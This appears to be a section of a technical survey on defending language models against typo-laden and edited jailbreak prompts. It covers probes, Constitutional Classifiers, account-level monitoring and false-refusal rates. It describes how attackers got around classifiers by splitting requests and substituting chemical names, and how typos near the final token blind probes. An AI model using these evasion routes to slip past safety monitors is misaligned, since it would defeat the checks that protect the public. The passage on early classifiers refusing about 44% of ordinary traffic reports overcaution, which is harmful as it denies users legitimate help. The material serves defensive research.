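This method needs no example replies for the penalty, but it copies the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. If the model answers a clean harmful request 1% of the time, perfect consistency means it also answers each variant 1% of the time. Because decoding is still random, repeated attempts can still succeed. The method therefore works best alongside training that makes refusals of clean requests more reliable.

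Training on one set of edits may not protect against others, and malicious prompts can still go undetected even when they contain edits seen in training. David and colleagues retrained a probe on misspelled and otherwise edited prompts, then tested it on malicious prompts with the same kinds of edits. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 93.8% to 98.0% of them, depending on the edit. Other forms of safety training have also left gaps. For example, the best-of-N attack got past a model with circuit breakers.

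### Classifiers around the model

The most detailed results on classifiers that check both prompts and replies come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model used the list to generate example prompts and replies, which the team then varied through translation, paraphrase and known attack techniques. The team trained two classifiers on this data. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the reply at any token.

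An output classifier has an advantage against typos because a model often answers a misspelled request in ordinary text. The classifier can then detect the harm from the reply alone. It loses this advantage when the model copies the odd spelling.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. The attacks included ciphers, translation and rewording, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of typos. Using more kinds of variation in the training data generally improved detection, which supports including edited prompts. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

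People later found ways around this design. Some split a harmful request into pieces scattered through a harmless text. Others had the model replace chemical names with innocent words, so the reply looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

The team then reduced the computation the system needs. In the final version, a probe on the model's own activations checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The team paid outsiders to attack each version and counted the high-risk strategies these attackers found, meaning those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

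| System | Classifier cost, earlier design = 100 | High-risk strategies found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

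The cost clearly fell, but the gain in safety is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 strategies in 198,000 attempts. Even if nothing had improved, there would be a 12% chance of finding one or none. These rates also can't be compared with the per-attempt probabilities in best-of-N, because those count single harmful answers rather than strategies.

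Skilled attackers outside the paid programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find strategies that worked across the target questions on the third system. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so blocking a misspelled request for help with fraud would still depend on the model refusing it.

### Typos and probes

A probe can serve as a first check that takes little compute, but typos can make it miss malicious prompts. David and colleagues trained one on activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It detected 97.4% of malicious prompts when they were unedited and 85.4% with the light dose of typing errors. A more complex classifier trained on activations from the same token did no better.

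The typos had such a large effect because most of them were near the end of the message, where the probe takes its reading. Probes that covered more tokens lost much less detection under the light dose of typos, but not always under the heavy dose, which has a typo in every second word. The table shows the loss in detection in percentage points.

| What the probe reads | Light typos | Heavy typos |
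|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging activations equally over the whole message works well when only a few tokens have typos. When half the words have typos, the distorted activations count as much as the others, whereas the last two methods can give them less weight. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues use also smooths its scores over many tokens, which should make it less vulnerable to a single typo.

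The team also tried two repairs that keep the probe at a single token. Retraining it on edited prompts raised detection under the light dose of edits to 93.8%, 3.7 points below its result on clean prompts. The other repair relies on a typo's effect on activations fading over the next few tokens. The software adds about 30 neutral tokens after the message, reads the activation at the last one, and removes them all before the model replies. A probe trained at this position detected 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of edited ones, a loss of 0.6 points.

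The later reading added under 4 milliseconds when the software handled one request at a time, and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

These results come from one layer of one model, and the training and test prompts came from the same 29 datasets. In a harder test, the team left one dataset at a time out of training and tested the probe on it. Across the seven datasets with both harmless and malicious prompts, the original probe detected only 38.9% of clean malicious prompts, while the repaired probe, which uses the later reading, detected 47.2%. Light typos lowered detection by 3.5 points for the original probe and 4.5 points for the repaired one. The repaired probe was still better overall, but it was no longer less sensitive to typos. Unfamiliar prompts hurt both probes much more than typos did.

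### Noticing repeated requests

Repeated attempts also give the provider more evidence. If a probe misses 14.6% of misspelled malicious prompts, it should flag about 17 of 20 variants sent by the same person. A system that treats each message separately may still answer the other three, but one that keeps a record can detect the pattern and suspend the account.

A limit on flagged messages works especially well with a filter. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and a filter lets through only 0.2% of the variants that would succeed. Without a limit, someone who makes 50,000 attempts has a 63% chance of success. If the provider suspends the account after 20 flagged messages, the chance falls to about 0.04%. With a limit of 20 attempts but no filter, the chance would be 18%.

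False alarms also add up. A user who sends only harmless messages would reach 20 flags after about 2,000 messages if the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, or after about 40,000 if it flags 0.05%. The provider could instead count only flagged messages that make nearly the same request within a short period. To compare requests, the system would have to correct the spelling first or use a measure of meaning that typos barely change. It should also allow for people who resend a question to correct a typo. These measures don't stop someone who uses several accounts or an open model.

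### Counting needless refusals

A filter that blocks all prompts will block every harmful one, so its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. The first classifiers that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside attackers performed well against them but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made them too strict for everyday use. The later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

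Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because most messages are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million messages are malicious. A probe that detects 97.4% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 974, but it also flags 9,990 harmless messages, so about 91% of its flags are wrong. This is less of a problem if a flag only triggers a closer check instead of blocking the message.

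*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) counts a defence as failed if it refuses more than 5% of harmless requests. Every defence it tested either exceeded that limit or let at least one attack through. People graded the responses, because a model used as both filter and grader would appear to be a perfect defence.

Testing how a filter handles surface edits requires harmless prompts with typos too. Armstrong and colleagues tested a Claude filter that blocked none of 250 harmless prompts and a Llama filter that blocked one, but none of those prompts contained deliberate edits. The filters also check for signs of trickery, which the typos in a harmless message might resemble.
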